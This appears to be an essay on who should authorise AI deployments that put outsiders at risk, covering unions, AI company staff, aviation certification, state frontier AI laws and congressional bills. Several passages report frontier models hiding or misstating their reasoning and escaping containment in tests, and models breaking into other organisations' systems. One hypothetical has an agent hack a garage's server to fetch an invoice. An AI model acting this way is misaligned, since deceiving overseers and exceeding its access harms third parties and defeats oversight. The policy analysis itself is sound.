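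Police unions show how far a union's interests can diverge from the public's. Dhammika Dharmapala, Richard McAdams and John Rappaport found that after a 2003 court ruling gave Florida sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively, violent misconduct rose substantially at sheriffs' offices compared with police departments, whose officers already had that right. One likely reason is that police unions negotiate procedures that make it harder to discipline officers.

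### Staff at AI companies

Staff at a company that builds AI models may create a risk for everyone else, and they are also among the few who can see it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models were hard or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

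Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

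The companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Staff and management might well agree on this, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's own evaluations had already led to the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the break-ins at other organisations.

Mills does not say how many employees share these fears, and the people she spoke to had no mandate from their colleagues. They are more useful as witnesses than as representatives, because a witness needs only knowledge and credibility. Many of these employees own shares that could fall if their company delays a model, which makes their warnings more credible.

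### Refusing military work

AI company staff have sometimes changed what their employers do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. That spring, according to press reports, about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London sought to join a union, partly over the company's military work.

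In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits.

An engineer needs nobody's permission to refuse to build a weapon, because she is deciding about her own work. But an elected government has a better claim than she does to decide for the public whether the armed forces should have that weapon. Staff can reply that voters know little about secret contracts, which is a good reason to tell voters more but does not give engineers the authority to decide for them.

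### Protection for people who warn

Staff can act as witnesses only if they can speak without losing their jobs, and American labour law gives them little protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute, but they did not mention it in the leaflets, and the Court treated the leaflets as disloyalty. An engineer who tells the public that her company's model is dangerous, without connecting this to her own working conditions, could be dismissed on the same grounds.

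The threat of losing shares can also keep employees quiet. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the requirement. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later called on AI companies to let staff warn the public when internal channels fail.

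California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people in the company. It covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, and it does not protect them if they go to a journalist. European Union law does protect people who go public about a breach of certain EU rules, if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent.

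### Shares and self-selection

Even well-protected staff may not want what outsiders want. Suppose a researcher owns $4 million of her company's shares, and delaying a model's release would cut the share price by 5%. The delay would cost her $200,000. An accident could be far worse for her, but she might think it unlikely, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose legal duty was to the company's charitable mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did within days. At the time, a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. The staff may have acted out of loyalty, and the board had explained itself badly, but the staff used their bargaining power to overrule the only people in the company with a formal duty to the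 public.

Staff also chose the work, and people who thought it too dangerous mostly did not apply. Several safety researchers have resigned. Those who remain probably accept more risk than the average person, although some joined because they were worried about the technology and hoped to make it safer.

### What representation requires

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that representatives must act in the interests of the people they represent and be responsive to them. Unions have to meet this standard for their own workers. American workers choose a union by majority vote, and federal law requires local unions to elect officers at least every three years. Members can also reject a deal. In February 2026, nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian voted down a deal their union had put to them and stayed on strike (HealthDay, 2026).

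A union with the sole right to bargain for a group must represent all of it fairly, including people it refuses to admit. The Supreme Court held this in *Steele* (1944), where a railway union that excluded Black workers had negotiated terms that pushed Black firemen out of their jobs. A hospital's union contract creates no similar duty to its patients.

| Who speaks, and for whom | Who chose them? | Whom must they serve? | Who can remove them? |
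|---|---|---|---|
| A union, for its workers | The workers | The workers | The workers |
| A union, for patients or customers | The workers | The workers | The workers |
| An AI company's staff, for the public | The company, by hiring them | Mainly the company | The company, by dismissing them |

Good intentions are not enough to let a union speak for the public. A union that has fought hard for patients may stop when its members need something else, and the patients will have no way to object.

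Kaiser could let its patients elect representatives to the AI task force, because they are members of its health plan and it has a list of them. Those representatives would owe a duty to patients, who could vote them out, but the task force could still only make recommendations. An AI company could not hold such an election for the people its internal models might harm, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

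## Who should authorise a deployment whose risks reach outsiders?

The main argument for letting a public body decide for outsiders is that many of the people an AI company's models might harm already elect their governments, while the company cannot hold an election among them. The public body's permission resembles a union's agreement, which binds members who voted against it. It is not consent, because some of the people the body represents would have refused.

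Voters elect a legislature, which sets legal standards for aircraft and medicines, and unelected agency officials apply those standards to each product. An American agency must normally publish a proposed rule, respond to the public's comments and give reasons that a court can review. Under nuclear law, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can also ask for a hearing on it. People living near a chemical plant have no such right to a hearing when its owner lets an AI agent control the valves.

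Elections do not give a say to people affected in other countries. An agent used by an office in Ohio can fill in a form on a Brazilian company's website, but the company's owners cannot vote in Ohio or US federal elections.

### What each tool demands before deployment

| Tool | What the firm must do before it deploys | Who can stop the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plan and test results | Nobody |
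| Independent audit | Let outside specialists check its work | Nobody, unless the law requires a pass |
| Licence | Prove to a regulator that it meets a standard, and wait | The regulator |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Buy cover | An insurer that refuses to sell it |
| Public deliberation | Explain its plans to a group of ordinary people | Usually nobody, because the group only advises |

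Disclosure costs firms little and gives journalists and researchers something to check, but the people at risk can seldom do much with it. An audit tests whether the published claims are true. Its value depends on the standard the auditor applies and on whether the firm can choose a lenient auditor.

Compulsory insurance deals with firms too small to pay for the harm they could cause. Each American nuclear power site must carry $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Under a similar rule, 1,000 firms like the $10 million one in the earlier example could cover $1 billion of harm by contributing up to $1 million each, and each would have a reason to worry about the others' safeguards. But the nuclear scheme caps what operators owe, so the public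 carries the risk of any harm above the cap.

Public deliberation suits broad questions better than decisions about single products. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends studying the country's abortion law and recommended changing it. Two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly could consider whether firms may let agents act on strangers' websites at all, but it could not meet every time a supplier released a new model.

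### How an aircraft gets its licence

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner in stages:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which safety rules apply. If the design has a feature that the rules did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
2. The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
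3. The manufacturer carries out the tests, the FAA or people acting for it check the results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft.
4. The FAA certifies the design. It then approves the factory and each individual aircraft separately.
5. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must report certain faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

Under the standard, no single failure may destroy the aircraft, and any combination of failures that could do so must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would experience a given combination of this kind about once in 333 years.

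A regulator could not yet ask this of an AI agent. Engineers know how often a valve sticks, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an agent exceeds its instructions. Testing could supply some, but to be 95% confident that an agent oversteps less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need to see it complete about 300,000 realistic tasks without a failure. The tester would have to start again when the supplier changed the model.

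Aviation also shows what happens when an approved product changes. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. As Dominic Gates reported in The Seattle Times in March 2019, the safety analysis sent to the FAA gave the limit of this movement as 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but some of the FAA engineers reviewing the system did not know. The software relied on a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

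### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. These laws rely on disclosure and audit, and no state has adopted anything like aircraft certification for AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage.

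Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. A company that keeps a model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish the report required for a release. Its framework must still cover the dangers of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those dangers, normally every three months.

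The public cannot see these summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The final law caps penalties at $1 million.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not count, and its models' break-ins at other organisations probably would not either.

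New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules. The office will also receive summaries of internal-use risk every three months.

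Large developers must file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This seems to cover models used only inside the company, but the statement mainly identifies the firm and its owners, so filing it is closer to registration than to a safety test.

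Illinois goes furthest. It also requires regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have expertise in AI safety and will check the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to a guide from the software distributor Carahsoft. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so an outsider harmed by a model cannot use it to sue.

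The Illinois auditor will examine whether a company kept its promises. Since the company writes its own framework, a cautious firm could fail for missing an ambitious target while a careless one passed for meeting an easy one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, makes a related complaint about California's law. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

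All three laws regulate the companies that build the models. An insurer or port operator that rents a frontier model and gives it access to outside websites has no duties under any of them.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

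| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | By blocking a dangerous model, though without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, or by emergency order |
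| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, explained that this version would have let federal rules override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had argued that the harm from a similar provision in an earlier draft would outweigh the good in the rest of that draft. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally backed it.

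Supporters see the lack of fixed standards as a strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. The weakness is that, without a federal standard, two organisations could test the same model, find the same faults and disagree about whether it was safe.

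Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a true licence. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The approval applies to release, so it might not cover a model that a company never releases.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a practical objection to any such gate. In its comments on another blueprint, the institute warns that the gate would be only as strong as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would run it. With too few staff, CAISI would have to delay models or approve them without adequate review. But there are only about five frontier companies, and the institute thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

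The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, explicitly covers internal deployment. Government evaluators working inside the companies would test models against government standards before internal or external use. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had asked the Senate to require examination of models before internal deployment as well as release.

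Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Emergency orders to halt a model, however, would be available almost immediately. Critics could also fairly question whether evaluators who work alongside the engineers would stay independent.

### Who would pay for harm to third parties

The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose an insurer rents an agent to process car repair claims. The agent cannot find an invoice, so it breaks into a garage's server to get it, and the garage spends $20,000 repairing the damage. Today the garage would probably have to prove that somebody was careless. The insurer could blame the developer for the model's behaviour, and the developer could blame the insurer for the permissions it gave. Under the draft, the garage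 could claim from the developer.

That would help outsiders, especially as developers usually have more money than the firms that rent their models. But the garage would still need to find out whose agent had broken in. It is also unclear who must have intended the action. If the insurer had told the agent to get the invoice by any means, the developer could argue that its customer had asked for the break-in.

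Developers can object that they do not choose how customers set up an agent, and that an insurer with no liability of its own might be careless with permissions. The law should probably let the garage claim from either firm and leave the two to divide the cost by contract. Trahan has proposed a separate CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

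### The industry's alternative

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. More recently, OpenAI has backed state AI safety laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. Outside evaluators would assess companies, but they could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The model would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).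 A fault like the one behind the Philadelphia tip would fall far below that threshold.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collected objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of letting it run. The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic promised to revise it after the backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

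There is a reasonable argument for involving a court. An official who can single-handedly block a product can also use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the government, and Anthropic had already fought the Pentagon over the military use of its models. But a judge could review a blocking order soon after the government issues it, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model running during the case. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models escaping containment better than those in the July FRONTIER Act.

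### Do officials know enough, and whose side are they on?

Firms know their own models better than any agency does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's law leaves risk management to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, while giving the state some power to check their claims. The report presents this arrangement as a way to gather evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

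Officials' lack of technical knowledge is a good reason for them not to write engineering manuals, but a weaker reason not to require proof. The FAA can demand a test of a Boeing wing without being able to design a better one. Similarly, an official can understand when a company cannot show what its agent will do on strangers' websites. The more serious problem is that most of the people able to judge the evidence work for the industry.

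Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is common, because an industry cares far more about its rules than any one member of the public does. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. AI policy also has a small pool of experts. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives the companies' safety reports. None of this suggests misconduct, and all three employers need such people, but it means that a future regulator will often be examining former colleagues.

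Publishing evaluators' findings and temporarily barring evaluators from jobs at companies they have tested would both reduce the risk of capture. Letting outsiders challenge a decision, as nuclear law does, would help more, because a captured official would then have to answer to people with a reason to look for mistakes. The risk of capture also has to be compared with the alternative of letting a company authorise its own deployment, since the company serves its own interests from the start.

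Approval can favour large companies, because many of its costs do not depend on company size. If approval cost $10 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from most duties. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, so the exemption may not last. Requiring licences for a few dangerous uses, but not for ordinary office agents, would burden small firms less than licensing every model.

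### What the public has been asked

Surveys show strong support for public rules and much less trust in those who would apply them. In a survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in April and May 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9% said AI should develop as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. On a separate question, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, more than chose either the government or the companies.

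In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

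These answers date from before AI agents were common at work, and the questions were about AI in general. Respondents weren't asked who should approve a system that a firm uses only on its own premises, or whether a workforce's agreement should count for more than a regulator's. Someone could want strict national rules and still think that the nurses should decide on a rota agent. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Most people will choose safety over speed when the question mentions no drawback, but they might answer differently if told that slower AI meant waiting longer for a new medicine. Hashim and colleagues mention a newer poll by Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, but it doesn't show who they think should approve a particular deployment.

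### Does an elected government have a mandate?

Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so a government can win an election without learning what the public thinks about AI policy. The same is true of most regulation, including aircraft certification, yet people still accept the FAA's authority because Congress created the agency openly and can change it.

On that test, a law has a better claim to legitimacy than an informal arrangement. The White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The policy may be sensible, but a future president could drop it without a vote in Congress, and outsiders have had little chance to comment on it.

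A mandate to permit a danger may also need to be stronger than a mandate to forbid one. If an agency blocks a safe model, people lose its benefits for a time, which can be a heavy loss if the model would have found a drug. But if the agency approves a model that causes a disaster, the victims cannot reverse the decision at the next election. A legislature therefore has reason to decide openly how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, instead of leaving that to the official who signs the approval. Even if the agency's mandate is weak, the company's claim to decide is no stronger, because voters never gave the company a mandate.

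### Four deployments

An office scheduling agent books meetings and assigns shifts, and has no access to anything outside the firm. Nearly all the risk falls on staff, so having a regulator inspect every such agent would waste time. The difficulty is finding somebody who can consent on the staff's behalf.

Driverless yard trucks can hit a dockworker or a visiting lorry driver who works for someone else. The dockworkers can bargain over jobs and rosters, but they cannot accept a risk on the lorry driver's behalf, so somebody outside the terminal has to set the safety standard. The only public decision at Pier 400 was about equipment such as charging stations.

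It may be hardest to decide who should authorise agents that can act on outside websites. Each poses a small risk, but there could soon be millions, so approving them one by one would be unworkable. General rules could require firms to identify their agents, keep logs, limit what the agents may submit and tell people promptly when something goes wrong. Existing computer crime law is of limited help because it mostly punishes deliberate intrusion, and the firm may not have intended any.

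An AI company's strongest internal model could harm people who have never heard of the company. Such models are few enough to approve individually, and the damage they could do is too large for compensation to be a sufficient safeguard. The company's staff may have valuable evidence about the model, but they cannot accept its risks on everyone else's behalf.

| Deployment | Who bears the risk | Whose agreement is needed | What current law requires | The gap |
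|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office scheduling agent | The staff whose time it manages | The staff, through a union or works council | Bargaining in unionised American firms; usually the works council's agreement in Germany; safety duties in New South Wales once its new Act is fully in force | Most American workers have no representative who could agree or refuse |
| Driverless yard trucks | Dockworkers, visiting drivers and sometimes neighbours | Dockworkers on jobs and rosters; a safety regulator on danger to everyone | Bargaining or consultation; general safety law, which in the United States mainly protects the firm's own employees | American law does not generally require anyone to approve the trucks on behalf of visitors |
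| Agent that can act on outside websites | Website owners, customers and strangers | Staff on how it changes their work; a public body on general rules for outside actions | Data protection, computer crime and liability law; the state frontier laws bind only the model's developer | No general duty to test the agent, insure it or tell the people it affects |
| AI company's strongest internal model | Potentially everyone | A public body with the power to refuse | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports in California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027; an annual Illinois audit from 2028 | None of the three state laws requires approval before internal use, and the public cannot read the risk summaries |
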